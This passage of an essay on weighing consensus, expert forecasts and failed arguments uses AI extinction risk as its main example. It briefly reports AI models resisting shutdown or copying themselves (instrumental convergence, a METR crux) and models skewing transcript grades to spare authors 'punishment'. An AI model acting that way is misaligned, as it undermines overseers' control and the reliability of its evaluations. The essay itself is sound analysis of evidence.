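Enke and Zimmermann found the same mistake with real newspaper articles. Participants had to predict Germany's economic growth in 2012. One group read an article about a joint forecast of 0.9% by several research institutes, and their median prediction was 0.82%. Another group also read about an earlier forecast of 1.3% by an institute in Halle, which the first article listed as a contributor to the joint forecast. Their median prediction was 1.1%, halfway between the two published figures.

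In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) studied how people respond to several articles that agree. In their first experiment, 240 people read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. Some read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts (a true consensus), while others read four that all cited the same expert (a false consensus). Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read only one article on each side.

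On a scale from 0 to 100, the true consensus made people 15 points more confident than the third group, and the false consensus made them 13 points more confident. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, although most participants could pick out the experts they had read about.

A reasonable excuse for this, close to Coady's objection, is that if four journalists all chose to cite one expert, that expert may be unusually good. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the journalists with students writing essays on a Swedish tax proposal, and got the same result. But the students might also have picked the source they found most convincing, so this change doesn't fully rule out the excuse.

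In another experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people which kind of consensus was more believable. Half chose true consensus. Those people then read the articles, and again showed no significant difference between the two kinds, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest one. But when the articles were about whether a bear had been seen at a school, people mostly ignored the repetition. Four articles citing four witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while four articles citing one witness raised it by 4. It is easier to see that four reports of one person's sighting are still one sighting than to see that the same is true of an economist's forecast.

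People sometimes discount experts who share a background. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) had participants read confident predictions from three economists that the stock market would crash, and from three biologists that Norway's salmon population would grow. Some participants then learned that the experts in each trio had studied at the same school and held the same theories. Their belief in the predictions fell, even when they didn't know whether the school was good or bad. Belief didn't fall among participants who learned that the experts had gone to different schools, although the difference between the two groups was less clear for the crash prediction.

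A later experiment was less encouraging. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (2025), asked people to imagine investigating a warehouse fire. An expert called Eric had reported arson. Two more experts were available, Robert, who had seen Eric's report, and Jimmy, who had not. Most participants wanted to hear from Jimmy, but his report changed their belief in arson no more than Robert's did. Everyone read both reports and had to imagine not having read Robert's when they judged Jimmy's, which may have blurred the difference.

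Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, found a similar gap between noticing dependence and using it. Their 80 participants read about pairs of doctors or forensic investigators who reached the same conclusion. When the second expert had read the first one's report, participants rated the dependence between them at 46 out of 100, compared with 11 when the second expert had not. But they were about equally confident in the conclusion in both cases, at 84% and 87%.

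One possible reason for the discount in the experiments about schools is that participants learned of the shared background in a separate announcement after the three predictions, with nothing else to react to. In the later experiments, the dependence was one detail in a longer story. Readers of an open letter are even worse off, because usually nobody tells them what the signers have in common.

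Someone who distrusts every consensus, however, could ignore the ones that deserve attention. Hossain and Okui (2024), in *Belief formation under signal correlation*, found that people give too much weight to strongly correlated information but too little to weakly correlated information.

### Signatures and surveys on AI risk

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

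The signers endorsed a policy, possibly for different reasons. The statement mentions fears of economic obsolescence and lost freedoms as well as extinction. A signature from someone who worries only about jobs is evidence that there is a case for a ban, but not that AI might kill everyone.

One commenter on the LessWrong post *false majorities* agreed that when people give opposing arguments for one position, it is a sign that someone is rationalising. But the commenter thought such a majority still deserved some weight, because studying a subject probably improves people's intuitions about it on average. It also helps if the people who agree are varied, as the signers of the superintelligence statement are. Bannon and Bengio probably didn't get their worries from the same book, so a flaw in one book is unlikely to explain both signatures.

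Barnett's question about prediction applies here. Hinton and Bengio had both been warning publicly about extinction since 2023. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that they would sign in 2025, so the two most famous scientific names on the list told such a reader almost nothing new. Their earlier warnings are still evidence, but counting their signatures as well would mostly count the same evidence twice. The signature of a respected researcher who had always dismissed the danger would have been much more informative.

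Now suppose a reader learns that 1,000 of the signers formed their view of the danger by reading the same book. With the invented numbers used for the five researchers, the first signature multiplies the odds by 1.5, and all 1,000 multiply them by 2. The signatures are useful evidence because they suggest that the book has no flaw its readers would easily notice. But a few people who came to the same worry through their own experiments, or who had read the book and knew of a good objection, would provide more evidence.

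The main gap in any open letter is that it omits how many people considered signing and decided against it, and why. A long list of signatures is weak evidence when the number of potential signers is huge, just as ten arguments are weak evidence when an advocate has picked them from an unknown number.

A survey avoids part of this problem because it counts people on both sides. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. This is much better evidence about what AI researchers believe than any list of signatures, though most invited researchers didn't reply. The survey also can't show how many respondents had thought about the question for themselves.

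In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, published by Severin Field in 2025, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas of this kind.

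Experts who are familiar with an argument would be more concerned on average than those who aren't, even if the argument were bad, because people who find an idea silly tend to stop reading about it. A lack of concern among experts who have never heard the argument is no evidence against it, since they would be unconcerned whether it was good or bad.

An expert's views may also come from different sources. Barnett points out that dependence is a relation between particular opinions, not between people. For example, an engineer who trains large models might predict their future abilities from experience, but rely on a popular book for the claim that such models would resist being switched off. The engineer's forecast could then be independent even though the view about resistance is copied from the book.

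Readers can also count the same judgement more than once when they use official reports. Bengio chaired the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. A reader might count the report as one expert judgement, Bengio's signature on the superintelligence statement as another, and an interview with one of the contributors as a third. Unless the signature and the interview draw on something the report left out, this repeats the mistake of the participants who averaged Germany's joint growth forecast with the forecast of a member of the group that produced it.

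## Combining forecasts made from overlapping reasons

A signature shows only which side someone is on, while a forecast also shows how confident they are. Suppose five people each start at 50% on whether a new bridge will open on time, look into it, and end up at 70%. Someone who hears all five forecasts then has to combine them into one.

If five forecasters who each say 70% all read the same engineer's report, they have one piece of evidence between them, and the combined forecast is still 70%. If they started from even odds and each found a different piece of evidence, and the pieces are conditionally independent, each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3. All five pieces together give odds of (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%. None of the forecasters made a mistake by saying 70%, because each had seen only one of the five pieces.

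If the evidence partly overlaps, the answer falls somewhere in between. It also depends on where the forecasters started. If the five forecasters had begun at 90%, their forecasts of 70% would mean that each had found evidence of a delay. If that evidence were independent, the chance that the bridge opens on time would be only about 1%.

### Averages, and how far to push them

The simplest method is to average the probabilities. An average can't be higher than the highest forecast, so it gives 70% for the bridge, which is right only if the five share all their evidence. Averages also tend to fall too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes this partly to the fact that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone who should say 98% can err upwards by only two points but downwards by many more,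 so random errors pull the average towards the middle.

A common alternative is to average the log-odds and convert the result back to a probability. For a probability *p*,

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Averaging log-odds gives confident forecasts more weight than averaging probabilities does, because log-odds are 0 at 50% and have no upper or lower limit. If one person says 50% and another says 99%, the average of the probabilities is 74.5%, but averaging the log-odds gives 91%. *Support for Geometric Pooling* finds that this method, also called geometric pooling, matches Bayesian updating better than averaging probabilities does. It keeps that advantage when forecasters have different starting points, and under looser assumptions about how much information they share. But it still combines five forecasts of 70% into a forecast of 70%.

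Getting above 70% requires *extremizing*, which means pushing the average further from the starting point:

combined log-odds = *s* + *d* × (average log-odds − *s*)

*s* is the log-odds of the starting probability, and *d* sets how far the combined forecast moves from it. For the bridge, a *d* of 1 leaves the forecast at 70%, 2 gives 84%, 3 gives 93%, and 5 gives 98.6%, which is correct if the evidence is independent. Choosing *d* therefore means choosing an effective number of independent arguments.

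Many forecasting researchers push the average towards 0 or 100%, whichever is nearer. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes the more precise version, pushing the average away from the starting probability. For the five people who started at 90%, pushing their 70% up towards 100% would move it in the wrong direction, back towards their starting point.

A wrong choice of *d* can cause large errors. Suppose five experts each receive a signal about a quantity that is the sum of all the distinct signals. If the signals are independent, a *d* of 5 gives the exact answer. If all five experts received the same signal, a *d* of 5 makes the squared error 16 times what it would be if nobody had asked them. The best compromise is a *d* of about 1.7. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) proves that when the signals of *n* experts may be either identical or independent,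 no fixed *d* can guarantee more than 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of the possible reduction in error. That is 56% for five experts and 18% for twenty. The two cases differ more as the number of experts grows, so not knowing the overlap does more harm.

### A model of shared information

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example with two coins, one fair and one two-headed. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. The combined forecast should also be 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but 4/5 if they watched different flips. Because the individual forecasts are 2/3 in both cases, they are not enough to determine the right combined forecast.

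In their *partial-information model*, an event depends on a large pool of small pieces of information, some for it and some against. It happens if the pieces in favour outweigh the rest. Each forecaster sees part of the pool and gives the correct probability based on that part. In the simplest version, every forecaster uses the same share of the pool, δ, and any two forecasters have a proportion λ of their information in common. The best combination of *n* forecasts is then

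z(combined) = *m* × √((1 − δ) / (1 − *m*δ)) × average of z(forecasts)

where *m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)λ)

The function z, which plays the same role as log-odds, converts a probability to a position on a bell curve, with 50% at 0 and 70% at about 0.52. The expression for *m* is the formula for the effective number of arguments, with overlap in place of correlation.

The table applies this to five forecasts of 70%, assuming that each person uses a tenth of the pool.

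| Information that two forecasters have in common | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| All of it | 70% |
| Half | 82% |
| A fifth | 95% |
| None | 99.98% |

The last figure is higher than 98.6% because this model makes the forecasters' pieces of information independent outright, instead of independent given the outcome.

Overlap is easiest to estimate from a long record of forecasts. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) uses the variance of one person's forecasts to measure how much information they use, and the covariance between two people's forecasts to measure how much information they share. A forecaster who knows nothing about any question gives the same forecast every time, while a well-informed one gives forecasts that vary widely from question to question. If two people use the same information, their forecasts also rise and fall together.

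If there is only one question, the model can still produce an estimate by treating all the forecasters as alike. The further their forecasts are from 50%, the better informed it assumes they are, and the closer the forecasts are to each other, the more it assumes their information overlaps. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tried this on 123 questions about world events, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date. The forecasts came from 44 *superforecasters*, people who had ranked in the top 1% of a forecasting tournament in its previous year.

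They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Same forecast for every question, equal to the share of events that happened | 0.152 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.132 |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.128 |
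| Partial-information model | 0.123 |

The model reduced the error of the plain average by about 7% without using any past outcomes. Satopää and colleagues also noticed that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing. The team's members are well informed and work together, so each forecast already reflects most of what the others know. The average of a less expert group, whose members each know something different, often needs more extremizing.

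### What one question can't reveal

The model assumes that forecasters are *calibrated*, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. If five people all say 70% because they share a false assumption, the model treats their agreement as shared information and leaves the forecast at 70%, without correcting the error.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) divides forecasting errors into random noise, bias (a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low), and errors from missing information. In four years of geopolitical forecasts, simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex methods also reduced bias and made better use of the information spread among forecasters. But no method can measure bias on a single question before the outcome is known.

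Adding forecasters can make a combined forecast worse. The forecasting site Metaculus compared AI forecasting programs with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a statistical tie, while a team of all 274 programs scored 12.08 points below. The weaker programs may have tended to err in the same direction, since errors in different directions would have partly cancelled.

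Human extinction is close to the worst case for these methods because it has never happened and would leave nobody to score the forecasts. A researcher could measure how much the same forecasters overlap on other questions, but two people who read different newspapers about Mali may have read the same book about AI. Skill on ordinary questions may not carry over either. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how this success fades on other kinds.

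### Do forecasters agree after exchanging reasons?

Forecasters can avoid having to estimate the overlap by sharing all their information with each other. In the partial-information model, forecasts differ only because people use different information, so after a full exchange everyone would give the same forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large test of this from June to October 2022, when 169 people took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease or existential risk in general. They forecast various threats to humanity in four stages. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to share their best arguments.

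*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in four months of discussion, neither experts nor superforecasters materially moved the other group's views. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as Bayesians. It makes more sense, they think, if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when a forecast is so distant that the result will never embarrass them. In support of this, Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

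Some readers of the results had a simpler explanation: the superforecasters had many other questions to answer and might never have absorbed the arguments about AI. The institute therefore organised a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

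The project had 22 participants. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated on a forum, and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, during which each had to summarise the other's view.

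The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate caused little of even this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a point about the evidence, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

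The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk. They and the organisers suggested about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

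Part of the disagreement was about timing. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups also gave similar chances, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, to a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including huge falls in population or well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

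The rest of the disagreement was about what kind of reasoning to trust. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps helped much with prediction. The concerned group started from the record of large animals that died out after humans reached their continents. Exchanging information won't remove this difference in starting points.

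Forecasts from people on the same side may also depend on each other. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take such a change as a sign of new information, not because they wanted to conform. But if people expect to follow their peers, eleven similar forecasts provide less evidence than eleven independent ones. The organisers also picked participants for their disagreement, so the size of each group doesn't show how common its view is.

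Anyone who wants a single number from the two final medians, 0.12% and 20%, has to make choices that no data can settle.

| Method | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 10% |
| Average of the log-odds | 1.7% |
| Log-odds pushed away from 50%, with *d* = 1.5 | 0.2% |
| Log-odds pushed away from 0.01%, with *d* = 1.5 | 19% |

The last two rows use the same formula and differ only in their starting point. Someone who starts at 50% infers that both groups found strong evidence of safety, so extremizing moves the combined forecast close to the sceptics'. Someone who starts at 0.01%, perhaps because humanity has survived for so long, infers that both found evidence of danger, and extremizing then gives almost the concerned group's forecast.

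### When almost everyone errs the same way

Forecasts about AI progress are easier to judge because the dates for many of them have already passed. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. But the vast majority of forecasts predicted much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies, who were saying that superintelligence was imminent.

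The panel has since come to expect slightly faster change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026 that included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier. Both times, they predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups halved. They had all watched the same nine months of AI progress, which may have narrowed the gap more than exchanging arguments would have.

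The groups were also close on when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined it as affordable AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

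When groups with different backgrounds forecast nearly the same date, their agreement may not make the date more reliable. These groups' shorter-range forecasts had also agreed, and were wrong in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored the previous 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

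The forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions, in about 2054. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. In October 2026 he wrote that AI seemed to have solved one the month before.

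Todd had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel's forecasts were lower, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

Averaging can't correct errors like these. If every forecast is too low, so is any average of them, and adding forecasters only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Averaging removes bias only when some people err in the opposite direction. Here the leaders of AI companies mostly did, though only slightly. Todd found that developments they had predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Including their forecasts would have improved the average, but a cautious reader in 2025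 had an obvious reason to leave them out because these leaders were selling AI.

Todd's account of his own errors suggests how a shared bias could have arisen. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether that would last. Todd often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also failed to appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a test takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects two more points each time will soon be far too low. Anyone who made the same two errors would have underestimated progress on almost every test, however carefully they had studied each one.

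For the same reason, Todd's results are weaker evidence of a general bias than the number of missed forecasts suggests. One burst of progress raised scores in both mathematics and programming, and probably revenue too, so several misses may count as only one. Forecasters also didn't underestimate every change, since most correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

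Todd thinks he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. The panel as a whole was slower to adjust. In the spring 2026 survey, it predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

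## How far failed arguments should move a reader

When an argument fails, its conclusion may still be true, but a reader who believed it partly because of that argument should now believe it less. How much less depends on how much support the argument gave, whether the reader had expected a better one, and whether its failure suggests that other arguments from the same source will fail too.

### Losing the support

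Suppose a reader gives a conclusion a 10% chance, then reads three independent arguments for it, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds rise from 1:9 to 27:9, a probability of 75%. If critics then refute one of the arguments, its ratio drops to 1 and the reader is left with the others.

| Arguments refuted | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One | 50% |
| Two | 25% |
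| All three | 10% |

If a reader gave a claim a 10% chance before hearing three arguments for it, refuting all three should return the reader to 10%, not to zero, because nobody has refuted the earlier beliefs behind that figure. The reader should go below 10% only if those beliefs partly rested on having heard the same arguments before.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI far more intelligent than people, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* mainly objects that the book never establishes one of its premises, that a capable AI must come to want things. But the republished review opens with an acknowledgment that Anthropic has since reported signs that this may be starting to happen. Anthropic had AI models grade transcripts. When it told them that a negative grade would get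 the transcript's author "punished", they gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When it told them that a positive grade would bring the punishment, they gave positive grades 3% of the time. If this result supports the premise, it does so whether or not the book's own argument for the premise was sound.

People can also lose too little confidence. Yudkowsky's *One Argument Against An Army* describes a fictional country, Freedonia, whose people have three reasons to blame neighbouring Sylvania for a series of meteor strikes. Someone objects that Sylvania earns billions from trade with Freedonia. A Freedonian repeats the three reasons and says that three beats one. When someone else objects that Sylvania has no space programme, the Freedonian gives the same reply. After a hundred objections, the Freedonian is surer than ever, having counted the same three reasons a hundred times. Each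 objection with any force should have lowered the Freedonian's confidence a little, even if Sylvania remained the most likely culprit. A reader who loses one argument out of three and replies that two are left makes the same mistake, because the fall from 75% to 50% already accounts for those two.

### When a failure counts against the conclusion

Suppose the reader, still 10% confident in the conclusion, asks a well-informed supporter to make the case. The reader thinks the supporter has an 80% chance of finding a good argument if the conclusion is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The supporter's argument turns out to be bad. The chance of that was 20% if the conclusion is true and 70% if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The reader's confidence falls from 10% to about 3%, although nobody has offered evidence against the conclusion.

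This follows from a rule known as *conservation of expected evidence*. If H is the conclusion and E is the event that the supporter gives a good argument, then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

A reader's confidence before seeing an argument must equal the average of the levels it might move to afterward, weighted by how likely each one is. Here the reader had a 35% chance of getting a good argument, which would have raised their confidence to 23%, and a 65% chance of getting a bad one, which would have lowered it to 3%. The weighted average is 10%, which was the reader's starting confidence. If a good argument would have raised that confidence, not getting one must lower it.

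*Updating on bad arguments* illustrates the rule with a question about octopuses and cuttlefish. The narrator gives a 10% chance that their last common ancestor was intelligent. Richard, a sensible friend, argues that it was, but the evidence he cites is irrelevant. The narrator should now go below 10%, and should drop further if Richard is the world expert on the evolution of these animals than if he is a layman known for arguing badly. Suppose a layman would find a good argument 10% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. His failure to find one should lower the narrator's estimate only from 10% to about 9.5%.

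Menon rejects this reasoning in *Arguments* and thinks a bad argument should not count as an observation, because a good argument is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. On this view, the listener should revise their opinion of the friend's reliability on the topic, but not their opinion of the claim.

If those two probabilities are equal, Menon is right about bad arguments, but a good argument from the same friend would be no evidence either. Menon doesn't seem to accept that. In the same essay, he advises people to change their minds when the opposing idea seems to be winning, and predicts that this will tend to lead them to sounder beliefs. The advice works only if good arguments are more common for true claims than for false ones, and in that case a bad argument for a claim is some evidence against it.

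Menon is right that the friend's reputation should suffer, but confidence in his conclusion can fall at the same time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Richard is a good arguer, with the 80% and 30% chances used above, and a 50% chance that he is a poor one, who finds a good argument 10% of the time whether or not the ancestor was intelligent. After he gives a bad argument, the chance that he is a good arguer falls from 50% to 42%, and the chance that the ancestor was intelligent falls from 10% to 7%.

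The economist Bryan Caplan went much further in the other direction in a 2019 post on Econlib. He accepts that a brilliant person's belief in a claim is evidence for it. But once a listener has taken that brilliance into account, he argues, the person's arguments should persuade only if they are even better than expected. Mediocre arguments from a great mind, he says, should leave the listener "actively repelled". For example, links in support of social justice that a very clever friend kept sending him made Caplan think even less of the movement.

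One reader of the post noticed that, oddly, the same link from a fool would have exceeded Caplan's expectations and counted in the movement's favour. The link is equally good in both cases, but the sender affects what Caplan can infer about arguments he hasn't seen. The clever friend would probably have found a better argument if one existed, while the fool might easily have missed it.

Another reader, Peter Gerdes, objected that people almost never make the best case they can, and that what they send on social media has more to do with their social status. Caplan's inference works only if the speaker knows the subject, wants to persuade the listener and has chosen the best argument available. An expert witness with months to prepare comes close to meeting these conditions, but a friend who forwards links does not. Menon's advice is correct when the speaker would argue equally badly for any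 claim, true or false.

### What failures reveal about the remaining arguments

A reader can also use the shared-flaw formula in reverse. With *c* again as the probability of a shared flaw and *f* as the probability of a separate failure, the probability of a shared flaw after *k* arguments have failed is

*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*fᵏ*)

The table again uses a 20% chance of a shared flaw and an even chance of separate failure.

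| Arguments checked, all failed | Probability of a shared flaw | Chance that the next one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% |
| 5 | 89% | 94% |

Suppose there is a 20% chance that six arguments share a flaw that defeats them all, and that otherwise each has an independent 50% chance of holding. If the first three fail, the chance that at least one of the others holds is 29%, because the failures make a shared flaw more likely. If the reader could rule out a shared flaw, the chance would be 87.5%.

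So a refutation can weaken arguments that nobody has challenged. In the example with three arguments, losing one lowered the reader's confidence from 75% to 50%. Suppose the failure also leaves a one-in-three chance that a shared flaw undermines the other two. If it does, the reader's confidence should be 10%, and if not, 50%. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives about 37%.

If a single argument survives a proper check, the reader can rule out a shared flaw, because that flaw would have made the argument fail. The chance that the next argument fails then drops back to 50%, however many have failed before. But this holds only if the check would have caught the flaw. A reader who shares the author's mistaken assumption will accept the argument anyway.

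The formula is for readers who know that arguments failed but not why, perhaps because they have only an expert's verdict. Readers who know the reason can use that instead. A cancelled factory would defeat all four tram arguments that relied on the growth forecast, but news that the nearby town's tram had lost money would defeat only one argument.

It also matters who chose which arguments to check. Suppose a list has ten arguments, and three that a reader picked at random all fail. The probability of a shared flaw rises to 67%, as in the table. Now suppose a critic went through all ten looking for three to refute. Even without a shared flaw, at least three of the ten would fail 95% of the time, so the critic's success raises the probability of a shared flaw only from 20% to 21%. This is filtered evidence again, but this time the critic did the filtering. If a critic honestly tried to refute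 all ten and managed only three, the result counts in the list's favour, because seven survived.

The order in which a reader checks arguments matters only if they stop early, as most readers do. Someone who starts with the weakest arguments and gives up when they fail has learned little about the rest. Suppose that, without a shared flaw, the strongest argument on a list has a 20% chance of failing and the weakest has an 80% chance. If the strongest fails, the probability of a shared flaw rises from 20% to 56%. If the weakest fails, it rises only to 24%, because that argument would probably have failed anyway. Even seven failures among arguments that weak would raise it only to 54%.

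A reader with time for one check should therefore usually ask supporters for their strongest argument and examine that. If it fails, the reader has reason to doubt that a better one exists, the inference Caplan wanted to draw from his friend's links. If it holds, the reader has one sound argument and knows that no flaw is common to the whole list, though the other arguments may still have flaws.

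There are two exceptions to checking the strongest argument. If it is so technical that the reader couldn't find a flaw even if there were one, they should check the strongest argument they can evaluate instead. And if they want to know how careful the author is, they should pick arguments at random, because an author will have taken the most care over the best one. A reader with time for several checks should take one argument from each group on their map of the premises, because two failures within one group may both come from a premise that the other groups don't need.

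### Do failed objections support the case for danger?

Stuart Armstrong, who has studied the risks of AI, argued in *The failure of counter-arguments argument* that failed objections can strengthen the case for an argument. A reader who finds an argument convincing may have missed a subtle flaw. If many knowledgeable critics have attacked the argument and all have failed, that is much better evidence than one reader's inspection. Armstrong thought the critics of the AI risk argument had constantly failed, and he estimated that the argument got 30% of its strength from its content and 70% from the failure of counter-arguments.

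One could read those percentages as shares of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If the whole case favoured danger by 10 to 1, the content would then contribute a factor of 2 and the failed objections a factor of 5.

An argument is more likely to be sound if many independent critics have looked for a fatal flaw and found none. Suppose each of ten critics has a 30% chance of finding such a flaw if it exists, independently of the others. All ten would miss it only 2.8% of the time, so if none of them finds a flaw, the odds that the argument is sound are multiplied by about 35. If a single equally skilled reader finds nothing, the odds are multiplied by only 1.4.

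But the ten critics may not be independent. A commenter pointed out that if a hundred experts make the same flawed objection, the later ones add little. Armstrong replied that the repetition would show the experts couldn't find a better objection. The commenter thought the objection might instead be the obvious one for that kind of expert, so nobody had looked further. If all ten critics look for flaws in the same place, they provide only as much evidence as one critic, and the ratio falls from 35 to 1.4.

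The replies can also share a flaw. Armstrong's main example was Karnofsky's critique of MIRI, which both Yudkowsky and Armstrong had answered. Armstrong himself said that the answers mostly repeated earlier points with a different emphasis, and that defeating such critiques had become "a kind of paint-by-numbers process". If one standard reply defeated most of the objections, a mistake in that reply would leave all of those objections unanswered at once.

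Someone also has to judge that the objections failed. Armstrong admitted that this was a judgement call, since the critics hadn't committed any logical fallacies. Several commenters worried that counter-arguments rarely convince people who strongly believe something, and one pointed out that creationists feel the same way about objections to creationism. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the judge would have dismissed any objection, however good. Ten failed objections then favour the argument by only 8 to 1, and further failures can't raise the ratio above 10 to 1.

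Another commenter argued that if an argument gains support when experts fail to refute it, it should lose support when experts have properly considered it and remain unconvinced. Armstrong agreed, but called this a small worry. Robin Hanson was the only person Armstrong could think of who had seriously considered the arguments and still rejected them.

That list has since grown, and Grace published a set of gaps in the basic argument in 2022. Someone who gave the failed objections a ratio of 5 and then finds one of Grace's objections convincing has to lower that ratio considerably. They may have to lower it further because a sound objection also weakens the original argument. Armstrong counted failed critiques in favour of the risk because successful ones would have lowered his estimate.

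### Is an unconvincing book evidence against its thesis?

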